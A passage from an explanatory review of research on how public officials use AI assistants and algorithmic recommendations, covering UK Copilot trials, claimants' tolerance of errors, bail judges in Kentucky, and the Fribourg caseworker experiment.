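Self-interest and concern for clients are also hard to separate. Clients who are served badly come back with complaints and follow-up questions, so an official who wants less work has a selfish reason to prefer a system that serves them well. An official may also value efficiency because it shortens the queue for clients. The strong effect of service quality could therefore reflect more self-interest than König and Weißmüller infer, and the effect of efficiency gains could reflect less.

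Such an experiment may also overstate willingness to delegate if respondents can't refuse both options, because someone who has to pick one of two systems will pick the less bad one, even if they would not want either in their office. Many German officials would also have had to imagine working with AI. According to *Country Factsheet Germany*, by the consultancy Public First, more than a third of German public servants say they have never used AI at work.

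The experiment is good evidence that officials do not think saving time is enough reason, in principle, to let a machine handle clients. It is weaker evidence of what they would do with 60 claims on their desk, because hypothetical choices can only approximate that situation. A study that was still collecting data in April 2026 addresses workload directly. In *Strategic Considerations and Self-Interest in Bureaucrats' Preferences for the use of AI*, Hemesath, Hornung and colleagues (2026) are asking German and Swiss municipal officials to choose between designs for automated systems. They are testing whether officials reject efficiency gains that eliminate jobs, and whether a heavy workload makes them prefer less human accountability.

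### Minutes that users report

Trials of generative assistants come closer to real working conditions. In most of the British trials, staff received Microsoft 365 Copilot, which drafts and summarises text in programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. They could choose whether to use it, and used it mainly for emails, meetings and documents. The trials therefore provide little evidence about how officials decide individual cases, but they do show how hard it is to establish that a tool saves time.

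A cross-government trial gave Microsoft 365 Copilot licences to 20,000 employees of 12 public bodies from September to December 2024. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports an average saving of 26 minutes a day. Drafting documents saved the most time, at 24 minutes, followed by creating presentations at 19 and tasks such as scheduling meetings at 9. Nobody timed the work, and participants estimated the savings themselves by choosing a range, from less than five minutes to more than an hour. The analysts then used the middle of each range and counted anything over an hour as 60 minutes.

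About 7,100 people answered the survey, and they were probably keener on Copilot than the other licence holders. Only 2% of them had not used it at all, while software logs show that around a fifth of all licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. If everyone who did not answer had saved no time, the average across all 20,000 licences would have been about nine minutes. That assumption is too pessimistic, but 26 minutes is probably too high for the whole group.

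The findings report advised readers to consider the estimate of time saved alongside research on what such estimates are worth. The UK government's press release, *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks*, omitted this caveat, converted the estimate into nearly two working weeks per person per year, and linked it to a drive to save £45 billion.

The Department for Work and Pensions, which runs Britain's benefits system and jobcentres, used a stricter method. *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compared 1,716 Copilot users with 2,535 colleagues without a licence, adjusting for job, grade and enthusiasm for AI. It estimated an average saving of 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks, with 26 minutes for searching for information and 25 for writing emails. Since both figures are higher than 19, that number seems to be an average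 across tasks, not a daily total.

When the department asked users directly, 63% said they saved at least half an hour a day. The comparison with non-users also relied on self-reports and had no measurements from before the trial. Licences went to volunteers and people their colleagues nominated, and adjusting for enthusiasm may not remove all the difference between them and everyone else.

Random allocation deals with that last problem. HMRC, the tax authority, gave out 3,000 licences at random across job roles, according to Collab365 Spaces' *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline*. After adjusting for uneven use and for bias in who answered the survey, HMRC estimated a saving of about 60 minutes a week, or 12 minutes a day. The estimates from these three trials fall as the methods get stricter, although some of the difference may arise because the organisations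 do different work.

Some reported time savings are higher. Users in a trial of AI coding assistants with 1,900 licences reported saving 56 minutes a day, according to the Government Digital Service's *Why you should use AI coding assistants in the public sector* (2025). The Government Digital Service's *AI coding assistant trial* based its main analysis on 424 survey responses. NHS England expanded access to Microsoft 365 Copilot after a 30,000-person trial that put the saving at 43 minutes a day, according to Constantin's *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff* (2026).

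### What happened when someone timed the work

For its *Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), the Department for Business and Trade had licence holders keep a diary for a week in November 2024. They recorded how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. The department checked some of its users' estimates against a clock.

The analysts then counted as lost any time users spent producing output they threw away or doing tasks they took on only because Copilot was available. The average saving fell from 2.1 hours per task to 0.5 for brainstorming, and from 2 hours to 0.6 for data analysis. Image generation went from a saving of 1.5 hours to a loss of 0.5 hours. People who are asked in a survey how much time a tool saves them are unlikely to count the time they spent making images nobody needed.

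Next, the evaluators watched six people do short tasks with Copilot and five do them without it. An analyst who did not know who had used Copilot scored the results from 1 to 5.

| Task | Time with Copilot (min:sec) | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4 |
| Making slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5 |
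| Analysing data in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

With so few people, one slow reader or one Excel expert could change the result for a task, and the department treats these results only as a supplement to the diaries. Still, Copilot users were slower and less accurate in the timed Excel sessions, although users had reported in their diaries that it saved them time on data analysis. Copilot users made slides much faster, but the slides were much worse, so measuring only time would have made Copilot look like a success.

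Copilot did best at summarising, the task closest to casework. The Home Office's asylum tool also condenses long documents. But the scorers judged the accuracy of Copilot's summaries by whether they answered set questions correctly, and an asylum caseworker may need a detail from the interview that such questions don't cover. At the Department for Work and Pensions, 85% of users rated the accuracy of Copilot's meeting notes as good or very good, but their confidence often came from already knowing the material. A caseworker reading a summary of a colleague's interview has no memory of the interview to check it against.

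Checking used up some of the time saved in these trials too. The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation findings* concluded that verifying and editing Copilot's output reduced the gain, and up to 7% of participants said Copilot added time to their activities. At the Department for Business and Trade, users spent less time on quality checks than they would have without Copilot for 51% of the emails and 48% of the meeting summaries they recorded in their diaries. For slides and code, they spent longer in about three in ten cases. Shorter checks may mean that the text was cleaner or that users trusted it more, and the diaries don't show which. Asked about the whole pilot, 22% of respondents recalled Copilot presenting false or misleading information as fact, and 43% did not.

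Saving staff time shortens a queue only if staff use that time to make more decisions. The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that the time saved with Copilot had raised productivity, although it had collected little data on this. Colleagues without Copilot had noticed no improvement. Some users spent the time on policy work, while others took training or went for a walk at lunchtime. At the Department for Work and Pensions, 89% of the users who answered a question about how they used the time said they had moved on to other tasks. Neither department measured whether staff finished more work.

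Most of this evidence concerns software from late 2024 and early 2025. The Department for Business and Trade's *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026), an evaluation of another assistant, came out in September 2026, a year and a half after the trial ended. AI models have improved a great deal since then, so the poor results for slides and spreadsheets may no longer hold, but users' estimates of their own time could be just as unreliable with a better model.

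### Use when nobody has to

A trial's adoption rate depends on how often someone must use the software to count as a user. The Government Digital Service reported a rate of around 80%, which included anyone who had used Copilot at least once in 30 days. At the Department for Business and Trade, 64% of licence holders used it in an average week, but only 30% on an average working day. Licence holders averaged just over one action each per working day.

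People liked Copilot more than this modest use might suggest. In the cross-government survey, 82% would not have wanted to go back to working without it. At the Department for Business and Trade, 72% of those who returned a diary were satisfied and less than 1% dissatisfied. About 30% of the department's licences had gone to randomly chosen staff, who were as satisfied as the volunteers. Copilot's appeal therefore seems not to have been limited to enthusiasts, although the random group supplied just 18% of the diaries, and staff who disliked it may not have bothered to write one.

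A heavy workload can also keep people from using a tool that would save them time. Staff at the Department for Work and Pensions often cited time pressure as a reason for their limited use of Copilot, even when they found it helpful. One said the day was so "frantic" that there was not always time to play with it, but that they would have been "gutted" to lose it. Others forgot it was there. The Department for Business and Trade found that people who had spent at least two hours teaching themselves to use the tool were more satisfied with it, although people who already liked it may have been more willing to spend those hours.

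Staff have to spend time learning to use an assistant before it saves them any. An overworked official can accept a recommendation that appears automatically in a case file without having to learn a new tool. Pressure may therefore lead officials in the same office to use an optional assistant less and rely more on built-in recommendations.

Some people avoided the software for reasons other than time. Among non-users at HMRC, 46% cited security and data privacy, according to Collab365 Spaces. Staff in legal and policy jobs at the Department for Business and Trade found Copilot less suitable because their work depended so much on exact wording and context. One Department for Work and Pensions user worried that it could eventually replace people.

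It is unclear how well the results apply to frontline officials. Operational delivery staff, who can include caseworkers, were among the most satisfied participants in the cross-government trial. The government also said in its press release that Copilot helped work coaches, who advise job seekers, provide support faster. However, the Department for Work and Pensions focused its own trial on central office staff and gave no access to frontline staff, such as those in jobcentres. Officials who draft briefings can usually choose which paragraphs to give to an assistant, but work coaches may have less time to make that choice while clients are waiting.

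Agencies have nevertheless made large decisions based on these trials. Microsoft's *AI Data Drop* reports that nine of the 12 public bodies in the cross-government trial kept their licences and that the British government expanded to 31,000 licences in total. Microsoft sells Copilot and has an interest in advertising this, but the renewals show that managers thought it was worth paying for, perhaps because their staff liked it, whether or not it increased output.

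### Faster decisions and more wrong refusals

Agencies often present speed as a benefit to the public. Before a public inquiry into Robodebt, Australia's notorious automated welfare scheme, the country's benefits agency announced it had processed 1.3 million claims in 55 days, a volume that normally took two and a half years. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) cite this in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* as an example of how governments report on automation. They asked 3,249 people in the United States and Britain how many extra errors they would accept for a faster decision.

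In the first of three studies, 987 Americans considered a benefit application that a public servant would take eight weeks to decide. An AI program would be one to six weeks faster but would wrongly reject 5% to 30% more applications. For each of the 36 combinations of speed and error, participants marked their preference on a scale from 0, definitely the public servant, to 100, definitely the program. On average, those answering for themselves accepted 2.4 percentage points more false rejections for each week saved. Among 1,000 applicants who qualified, this would mean 24 more refusals for everyone to get an answer a week sooner.

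The second study asked 1,462 people in Britain about Universal Credit, the country's main benefit for people of working age, and found that they would accept a 5-point loss of accuracy to shorten the wait by a week. This was twice the loss accepted in the first study, but a week was a quarter of the wait in the British scenario and only an eighth in the first. In both countries, people gave up about 2 points of accuracy for each tenth cut from the wait. When the program was exactly as fast and accurate as a public servant, the British participants still slightly preferred the public servant.

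People who were claiming benefits at the time were less willing to let AI decide. Their answers averaged 5.9 points lower on the scale in the American study and 5.7 points lower in the British one. The gaps were small but went in the same direction for every combination of speed and accuracy. Telling some of the British participants that a claimant could appeal to a public servant made no difference to their preferences, even though they believed it. If an agency offers an appeal route to compensate for more errors, claimants may not accept the exchange.

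In the third study, Dong and colleagues had 800 Americans, half of them claimants, choose between pairs of AI programs. This time they also told participants that public servants took 40 working days per decision, with 30% false rejections. Claimants cared almost as much about accuracy as other people did, but they gave only about half as much weight to speed, which is surprising because they are the ones who wait. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may have other priorities that non-claimants fail to recognise. A wrongful refusal may also be worse than a longer wait for someone who depends on the money.

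The scenarios never included a program that was more accurate than a public servant, so the results do not show that claimants would reject one. Participants also came from an online survey platform and had nothing at stake in the decision. A person with an eviction notice might value getting a decision one week sooner far more than the average claimant in the study did.

The disagreement between claimants and everyone else matters because the people who save time are usually not the people affected by the errors. In the invented example, an office that stops checking saves 15.2 minutes per claim, even after counting the time spent on corrections. The eight additional mistakes per 100 claims mainly affect applicants, though applicants also benefit from a shorter queue if their decision is right. If an agency surveys the general public to decide how to balance speed against accuracy, claimants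 will be a minority of respondents, as they were in the representative American sample, where they made up a fifth.

People may misjudge claimants' views even when they try to be accurate. In the British study, Dong and colleagues offered participants 3 pence for each guess that came within 5 points of the other group's average. Claimants guessed non-claimants' answers about correctly, but non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to accept AI by 4.2 points. Knowing claimants personally, having claimed other benefits or expecting to claim soon did not measurably improve the guesses. Caseworkers who meet claimants every day may do better than the general public, but the study did not test them.

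## How accountability and fear of blame shape the choice

Officials may have to answer for a wrong decision to a supervisor, an auditor, a court or a newspaper. How much blame they face can depend on whether they followed the automated decision system or overrode it. An official who wants to avoid blame can therefore have good reason to follow a system that makes more mistakes than they do.

### Expected blame

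An official's expected blame is the chance that a decision is wrong, multiplied by the blame for getting it wrong. In an invented case, a tool that recommends whether to approve benefit claims is wrong 20% of the time, while an experienced official is wrong 10% of the time. If the official follows the tool and the decision turns out to be wrong, the manager puts it down to bad luck, so the blame is 2. A wrong override leads to a formal review, so the blame is 6. The units are arbitrary, and only the ratio between the two numbers matters. The expected blame is then:

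- for following the tool, 0.20 × 2 = 0.4
- for overriding it, 0.10 × 6 = 0.6

The official has less to fear from the less accurate source, and so follows the tool.

This calculation is rough because it uses error rates for all claims, while the official has to choose only when the tool disagrees with them. Suppose that every claim is either approved or refused, and that the tool and the official make mistakes independently. In 100 claims they will disagree on about 26, and the official will be right on about 18 of those and the tool on about 8. Following the tool in all 26 leads to 18 wrong decisions and 36 units of blame, while overriding it leads to 8 wrong decisions and 48 units. The official still receives less blame by following the tool, even though doing so produces ten more wrong decisions per 100 claims.

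Now suppose that a wrong decision in an office without the tool would bring blame of 4. With the tool, a wrong decision brings 2 less blame if the official followed the recommendation and 2 more if the official overrode it. The reduction is reputational cover, the protection from blame that an official gains by having followed a recommendation. In this example, neither change alone would be enough to make the official follow the tool, but the two together are.

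Officials also escape blame for mistakes that nobody discovers. As McKay points out, a judge's mistake comes to light only if the judge was lenient. Everyone can see when a released defendant misses court or is arrested again, but nobody finds out whether a defendant kept in jail would have caused no trouble. Judges who fear blame therefore have a reason to be harsh even without software, and a software recommendation can strengthen or weaken that reason.

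### Bail judges in Kentucky

Much of the evidence for reputational cover comes from Albright's study of Kentucky. In June 2011, a state law attached a recommendation against money bail to the low and moderate risk bands that judges already had. The state calculated the bands the same way before and after the law, so Albright could separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction, which agencies usually introduce together.

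Within 24 hours of a booking, a court employee phoned a judge and described the defendant and the alleged offence. The judge decided on bail in a few minutes. Under the new law, the employee also passed on the recommendation. A judge who disagreed had to give a reason, but a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough.

Albright contrasts two theories. If a recommendation matters only because it gives judges information about a defendant's risk, the law should have had no effect, since judges could already learn the risk band. If a recommendation makes a lenient mistake less damaging for the judge, release without money bail should have become more common in the low and moderate bands and stayed the same in the high band.

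The second prediction came true. Albright examined about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013, excluding offences for which the same law told police to stop making arrests. Before the change, 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges released only about a third of defendants without money bail. After it, the rate of release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 15 percentage points relative to the rate for high-risk defendants, an increase of about 50%.

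That figure may be too high because the law also made it compulsory to discuss the risk band, which had previously been optional. Some judges may have been reacting to a band they had not heard before. Albright dealt with this by looking at cases close to the cut-offs between bands:

1. At the cut-off between moderate and high risk, the recommendation applied to defendants with 13 points but not to those with 14. The jump in lenient decisions at this cut-off grew from 6.5 points before the law to 12.7 points after it, a difference of 6.2 points.
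2. At the cut-off between low and moderate risk, the recommendation was the same on both sides, so any jump came from the band alone. It was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after. The ratio suggests that judges were already using the bands in about 80% of cases.
3. Judges who heard the band for the first time could therefore account for at most 1.6 of the 6.2 points, which leaves between 4.6 and 6.2 for the recommendation.

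Judges made lenient decisions in only 16% of cases just above the cut-off, so the recommendation increased lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30–40%. These figures come from the April 2025 version of the study; Albright's November 2024 version gave a single figure of 40%.

Albright also looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who had none of the listed risk factors. Any judge could tell that these defendants were low risk, so the risk band gave judges no new information. Release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points in this group, from 66%.

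### Cover or obedience

Albright infers from this pattern that the law protected judges' reputations, and told McKay in an interview that "some of the blame for a lenient choice" may now go to the legislature. But nobody measured how much blame judges faced or expected, and the direct evidence is anecdotal. Judges in New York City, for example, routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. After a man released on low bail killed someone in Milwaukee, the chief prosecutor there faced calls for removal, partly because the bail did not fit the risk assessment.

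The results are much stronger evidence against the explanation that judges learned something new about defendants' risk than against other rival explanations. Judges may have followed the recommendation out of respect for the legislature, because they saw it as elected lawmakers' view of how many people should await trial at home. That motive would lead to the same decision as using the legislature as cover against blame. Some judges may also have taken the suggested option because it was the easiest one in a short phone call.

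Judges did not always follow the recommendation. If they had, release among low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points, according to the American Constitution Society (2018). Albright measured something slightly different, release without money bail, which rose 15 points from a starting rate of 31%. That implies judges still set money bail in roughly half the cases where the law advised against it.

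### Before an election

If fear of blame affects judges' decisions, they should decide differently when more people are watching. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, tested this with judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, judges seeking another term became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their release decisions returned to normal soon after the election.

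Angelova and colleagues studied 38,953 bail hearings between November 2016 and July 2019, comparing 17 judges who faced re-election in 2017 with 38 who did not. They checked whether the judges facing re-election were getting riskier defendants or more serious charges around election time. The algorithm recommended detention in 20% of cases, but 67% of those defendants went free before trial, so judges normally had little difficulty departing from it.

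Judges' return to normal after the vote counts against learning as an explanation, since a judge who had discovered that the algorithm was right would have kept following it. The return fits the blame model well, because an opponent can use a release against a recommendation to detain in a campaign advertisement, and this danger is greatest in the last weeks before the vote. However, an election also gives judges a reason to be tough whether or not they have an algorithm. Wanting to look tough and wanting the protection of a recommendation would both have led judges to detain more high-risk defendants.

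Angelova and colleagues found that when judges followed the algorithm more often, the share of defendants who missed court or faced a new arrest changed little. This may be because judges who agree with an algorithm out of fear do not necessarily agree in the right cases. Outcomes changed little even though 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, as Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*.

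### The cost of departing from a recommendation

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, use a mathematical model to work out what happens when officials pay a personal price for departing from advice. Their official chooses between a safe action, such as jailing a defendant, and a risky one, such as release. Jailing someone who would have behaved well has a cost J, and releasing someone who then offends has a cost R. An official who cares only about these two costs will release a defendant if the chance of trouble is no higher than

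J / (J + R)

If jailing the wrong person costs 1 and releasing the wrong person costs 3, the limit is 1/4, or 25%. McLaughlin and Spiess then add a cost D, which the official bears only if a release goes wrong after the algorithm recommended jail. For those cases the limit becomes

J / (J + R + D)

With D at 4, the limit falls to 1/8, or 12.5%. Suppose the judge has heard the defendant's answers in court, has weighed the recommendation as evidence, and still puts the risk at 20%. The extra cost leads the judge to jail a defendant they would otherwise release.

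The decision then loses the judge's own knowledge. A recommendation helps because it adds information from thousands of past cases to what the judge learns from seeing the defendant. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that when D is zero, a recommendation that the official interprets correctly cannot make decisions worse on average. When D is large, giving a recommendation can be worse than giving none. The damage tends to be greatest in uncertain cases, because an official who is sure of the answer has no reason to fear the penalty for being wrong.

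Officials may face an added cost if they depart from a recommendation and the outcome is bad. A bad outcome can trigger an audit, and an auditor who already knows how the case ended may find it hard to judge the original decision fairly. Doctors accused of malpractice, for example, have to show that they kept to accepted practice. The cost may also be purely psychological, because people tend to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, and an official may measure losses relative to the recommended action.

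The model also suggests how an agency could redesign its system. If officials are afraid to depart from a recommendation to jail, the system should generally recommend jail less often than would be best without that fear. It could also give no recommendation in borderline cases, leaving officials free to use what they know. This works only if a wrong decision made without a recommendation carries no extra blame, and McLaughlin and Spiess have no data on whether managers would be so forgiving.

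The model fits the behavior of judges before an election better than it fits the Kentucky case. Kentucky's law recommended release, so judges departed from it by setting money bail. When setting bail is a mistake, the mistake is usually invisible, so a penalty for it would rarely apply. The increase in lenient decisions is easier to explain if the recommendation protected judges from blame for the more visible mistake of releasing someone who then offends.

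### Judges and civil servants

Most frontline officials, unlike judges, work for managers who monitor their results and influence their promotion. Judges may have to stand for election, but they have high status, the law expects them to exercise independent judgement, and no line manager reviews their cases every month. Ordinary civil servants cannot be voted out and often have secure jobs, but they can still fear their managers. Some Polish job centre clerks, for instance, were afraid of what their supervisors would do if they changed a profile that the software had assigned. Civil servants may therefore care less than judges about newspapers and more about what their manager can see on a screen.

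Swiss employment offices are a good place to study how accountability shapes this choice, because supervisors there regularly discuss results with caseworkers, using an index that ranks offices on four measures. Half of the index depends on how many days of benefit an office pays out, and the rest on long-term unemployment, people who exhaust their benefits and people who register again. In a 2013 survey, 23% of caseworkers had written targets linked to the index, and another 57% had supervisors who discussed the measures without setting formal targets.

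### The Fribourg experiment

In 2013 the employment service of the Swiss canton of Fribourg temporarily introduced a system that predicted how many days each new job seeker would take to find work. It was meant to identify people at risk of long-term unemployment early, so that caseworkers could give them more support. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) analyses what caseworkers did with the predictions.

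At the first meeting, the caseworker assessed the person's motivation, self-confidence and job search, and estimated how long the person would be unemployed. The software combined these answers with administrative records, using about 250 variables. It made a prediction for everyone but displayed it for only half of the job seekers, chosen at random. Each caseworker therefore had some clients with a visible prediction and some without, so the difference cannot be due to keener or better caseworkers. The analysis covers 3,183 job seekers who registered between October 2013 and February 2014, and their 86 caseworkers.

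The caseworkers had not asked for the system. At first most of them refused to fill in the questionnaire, which they found slow and repetitive. Participation settled at about 90% after supervisors issued instructions that made it almost compulsory. But caseworkers remained free to decide what to do for each client, including how often to meet, whether to offer a training programme and when to impose a sanction.

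The table gives the effect of displaying the prediction, in percentage points, calculated from Arni and Körtner's regression results.

| Predicted time to find work | Second meeting within 30 days | Found work within 3 months | Found work within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 90 days | +5.9 | +6.6 | +5.0 |
| 91 to 180 days | −1.1 | −0.8 | +2.7 |
| Over 180 days | −1.5 | −0.7 | −0.8 |

Caseworkers gave more attention to people with short predictions, the opposite of what the employment service wanted. The share of all job seekers who had an early second meeting barely changed, so caseworkers seem to have moved effort from some clients to others. They did not noticeably change how often they imposed sanctions, how many applications they required or how many people they sent on programmes.

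People with short predictions also found work sooner. The effects on early meetings and on finding work within three months differ from the middle group's by more than chance would easily explain. Arni and Körtner also report an effect at 12 months, but their estimates for that period are too uncertain to show whether the groups differ. They found no sign that the jobs were worse, since later earnings and the share of people who became unemployed again were about the same with and without a visible prediction.

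The extra meetings can hardly explain all of the faster job-finding. For every 100 people with a short prediction, there were about six more early meetings and nearly seven more people in work after three months, so every extra meeting would have had to lead to a job. Caseworkers may also have helped in ways that were not recorded, or chance may have inflated one of the estimates.

### How a prediction should have worked

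Arni and Körtner set out what the employment service expected in two steps. First, the caseworker combines their own estimate with the prediction:

b̃ = λb + (1 − λ)p

In the formula b̃ = λb + (1 − λ)p, b is the number of days the caseworker originally expected, p is the algorithm's prediction and b̃ is the new estimate. The weight λ measures how strongly caseworkers trust their own view, from 0 if they adopt the prediction to 1 if they ignore it. For example, a caseworker who expects 100 days, sees a prediction of 60 and has a λ of 0.9 will arrive at 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 60 = 96 days.

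Next, the caseworker decides how much effort to make, on a scale from 0 to 1. Effort e shortens the expected time out of work from b̃ to b̃(1 − e), but it also costs the caseworker time and energy. Arni and Körtner write the caseworker's payoff as

−αb̃(1 − e) − (β/2)e²

where α is how much the caseworker minds long unemployment and β is how costly effort is. One more unit of effort brings a benefit of αb̃ and an added cost of βe. The best choice is where the two are equal, which gives

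e* = αb̃/β

Under this rule, caseworkers work harder for people they expect to be unemployed for longer, because there are more days to save. If α/β is 0.003, the caseworker in the example would make an effort of 0.30 without a prediction. A prediction of 60 days would lower the effort slightly, to 0.003 × 96 = 0.29, while a prediction of 200 days would raise the estimate to 110 days and the effort to 0.33.

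The experiment should have turned out this way if caseworkers had used the predictions only as information. Arni and Körtner could compare first and later estimates for only 1,174 job seekers, because many caseworkers did not fill in the second questionnaire about three months later. Caseworkers changed their minds whether or not they had seen a prediction, and the prediction made only a modest difference, mostly when it was short. By the second questionnaire, they had also had months to learn from the job search, which makes the initial effect of a prediction hard to detect.

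### How blame could reverse the effect

Arni and Körtner explain the opposite result by adding a supervisor who can see the prediction. Without a prediction, a supervisor who notices that a client has been unemployed for six months cannot easily tell whether the caseworker did too little or the client was hard to place. A prediction of 60 days of unemployment makes it less believable that the client was hard to place.

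In the model, the supervisor expects each case to end within κp days, where κ is a number that says how strict the supervisor is. The caseworker suffers a penalty γ if the expected time out of work is longer than that. To avoid the penalty, the caseworker has to choose an effort of at least

1 − κp/b̃

If κ is 1, meeting the supervisor's standard for a client with a prediction of 60 days requires an effort of 1 − 60/96, or about 0.38. The caseworker would otherwise choose 0.29. A client with a prediction of 200 days, whose case meets the standard without any effort, gets 0.33. If the penalty is large enough, the client with the 60-day prediction therefore gets more help, despite having better prospects.

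In a second version of the model, luck also affects how long a client is unemployed, so effort can only reduce the chance of missing the standard. Effort then matters most when the standard is hard but possible to meet. A caseworker who expects a client to be unemployed for 300 days may consider a prediction of 60 hopeless and not try to meet it. Caseworkers should therefore respond most strongly when they and the algorithm both expect a short spell of unemployment.

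The data fit the model fairly well. When the caseworker and the algorithm both expected a person to find work within 90 days, displaying the prediction raised the share of early second meetings by about 13 points, the largest increase for any combination. When both expected it to take 91 to 180 days, the share fell by 7 points. But the share also rose by about 5 points when the caseworker expected the person to find work within 90 days and the algorithm placed them in the middle group. The model does not obviously explain why a less demanding prediction had this effect.

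### Learning, easy cases and blame

Learning from the prediction is a poor explanation for what happened in Fribourg. Under the effort rule, caseworkers who learn that someone will soon find work should spend less time on that person. The algorithm's predictions also gave caseworkers very little to learn from, since they explained less than 1% of the variation in how long people were unemployed, compared with 3.3% for the caseworkers' own estimates. On average, a prediction that was 100 days longer corresponded to only about four more days of actual unemployment.

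Caseworkers may also have used the prediction to find people who were nearly ready to start work, believing that an extra meeting helps such people most. This kind of learning is harder to rule out, because Arni and Körtner did not ask caseworkers whom they thought they could help most. The faster exits among people with short predictions are compatible with this belief.

The evidence points against another possible explanation, "cream-skimming", which means concentrating on easy cases to improve one's results. Caseworkers who do this should favour clients they consider easy with or without an algorithm. But among clients whose predictions remained hidden, those whom caseworkers expected to find work quickly did not get more early meetings than others. Official guidelines also called for less frequent meetings with the most employable clients, at least every two months compared with once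 or twice a month for many of the others.

This weakens the case for cream-skimming but does not refute it. Caseworkers may not have trusted their own guesses enough to act on them until a coloured scale on the screen made promising clients easier to pick out. The algorithm would then have helped them choose easy cases, even if no supervisor was involved.

The blame explanation also requires that supervisors could see the predictions and used them to judge caseworkers, which Arni and Körtner assume but did not measure. A follow-up experiment could show every caseworker the prediction but let supervisors see it for only half of the clients. If blame is the reason, caseworkers should favour clients with short predictions only when a supervisor can see the prediction too.

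The algorithm's poor accuracy limits what other agencies can learn from the result. People with short predictions were hardly easier to place than anyone else, so caseworkers were responding to a label. A more accurate system would give caseworkers a better reason to change their minds, which might outweigh any fear of blame. But it would also make the supervisor's standard more reasonable and harder to dispute, which could increase that fear. The Fribourg results do not show which effect would be stronger. The weak link between predictions and caseworkers' estimates did help the researchers, because it gave them many cases in which the two disagreed.

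### When a prediction takes cover away

Kentucky's system may have protected officials from blame, while Fribourg's may have exposed them to it, because the two systems produced different outputs and officials had to answer for different things. If a judge follows a recommendation and the defendant then commits a crime, the judge can cite the recommendation. A caseworker who receives a prediction of how long someone will be unemployed must still decide what to do. If the person stays unemployed longer than predicted, the caseworker has no recommendation to cite and can no longer use the usual excuse that the case was difficult.

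The same prediction system can also protect caseworkers from blame. A caseworker whose client has a prediction of 300 days can show the supervisor that nobody expected a quick result. Arni and Körtner's model implies that predictions protect caseworkers in cases that look hard and expose them to blame in cases that look easy. A caseworker who fears blame then has the least reason to make an effort in the hard cases, where the system was supposed to help.

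Officials can still use a score as cover against blame when the agency gives it to them without advice. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that people can read a high risk score as a recommendation even if the system suggests no action. A child protection worker who closes a case with a score of 19 out of 20 can therefore appear to have gone against a recommendation, even if the manual says the score is for information only. If the child later comes to harm, investigators will probably ask about the score.

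What supervisors review may therefore matter as much as what the system displays. Reviewing overrides encourages staff to agree with the system, while comparing outcomes with predictions gives them a reason to concentrate on cases with favourable predictions. An agency could weaken both incentives by reviewing a random sample of decisions, including those that followed the system, and asking whether the official's reasons were sound at the time. In the invented case, this would bring the values of 2 and 6 closer together, and the official would override the system once their ratio fell below about 2.25.

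### Feeling responsible

Officials may also blame themselves. Hüholt (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains*, reports two experiments with 5,639 people on whether they would hand over a moral decision. The choice was between donating a mosquito net for one child and donating vitamin supplements for seven. Participants could decide for themselves or delegate the choice, some to an AI and others to another person.

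In the larger experiment, 27.8% of participants delegated the choice when they could give it to an AI, and 18.3% did so when they could give it to a person. Some participants knew that their decision could lead to a real donation, while for others it was hypothetical. Real consequences raised delegation to the AI from 25.9% to 29.7% but lowered delegation to a person from 20.7% to 15.9%. Participants seem to have found it harder to pass a real decision to a person than to a machine.

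People who delegated to the AI rated their responsibility at 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.1 for those who could have delegated but decided for themselves. The gap was smaller when the delegate was human, at 3.2 against 4.0. Because participants chose whether to delegate, the experiment cannot show whether delegating made people feel less responsible or whether people who already felt less responsible were more willing to delegate.

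Participants who could delegate to the AI also rated its abilities slightly higher when the donation was real (2.8 out of 5) than when it was hypothetical (2.6). The rating did not change among those who could only delegate to a person. Hüholt suggests that people convince themselves that the AI is capable so that they can hand over a difficult choice with a clear conscience. The reasons participants gave in the smaller experiment fit this idea. Of the 27 who delegated to another person, 12 said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Only 13 of the 68 who delegated to the AI gave that reason, while 30 said the AI would make a better decision, although they knew nothing about how it worked.

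The participants were students and members of the public who made a single decision, and no supervisor would ask them about it afterwards. They also gave up the decision entirely, whereas an official who follows a recommendation still has to sign it. Officials may feel a stronger duty to decide for themselves, because deciding is their job. But they make such decisions every day, often about people they have met, and may be more relieved than the participants to share the responsibility.

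## When officials follow, discount or ignore the output

Officials who are not worried about blame still have to decide whether an output adds to what they already know. Much of the recent evidence on this comes from child protection in the United States, where several counties give staff a risk score when someone reports possible abuse or neglect. Researchers have transcribed staff meetings, run randomised trials and checked what later happened to the children.

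### What a score adds to the file

A score helps an official make a decision if it adds new information that could change what the official does. Suppose a caseworker investigates when the chance of serious harm to a child is 30% or more. After reading a report about a child, the caseworker puts the chance at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The software then displays a high score, which is three times as common among children who later come to harm as among those who do not. The odds rise to 3 to 4, or a 43% chance, so the caseworker should investigate.

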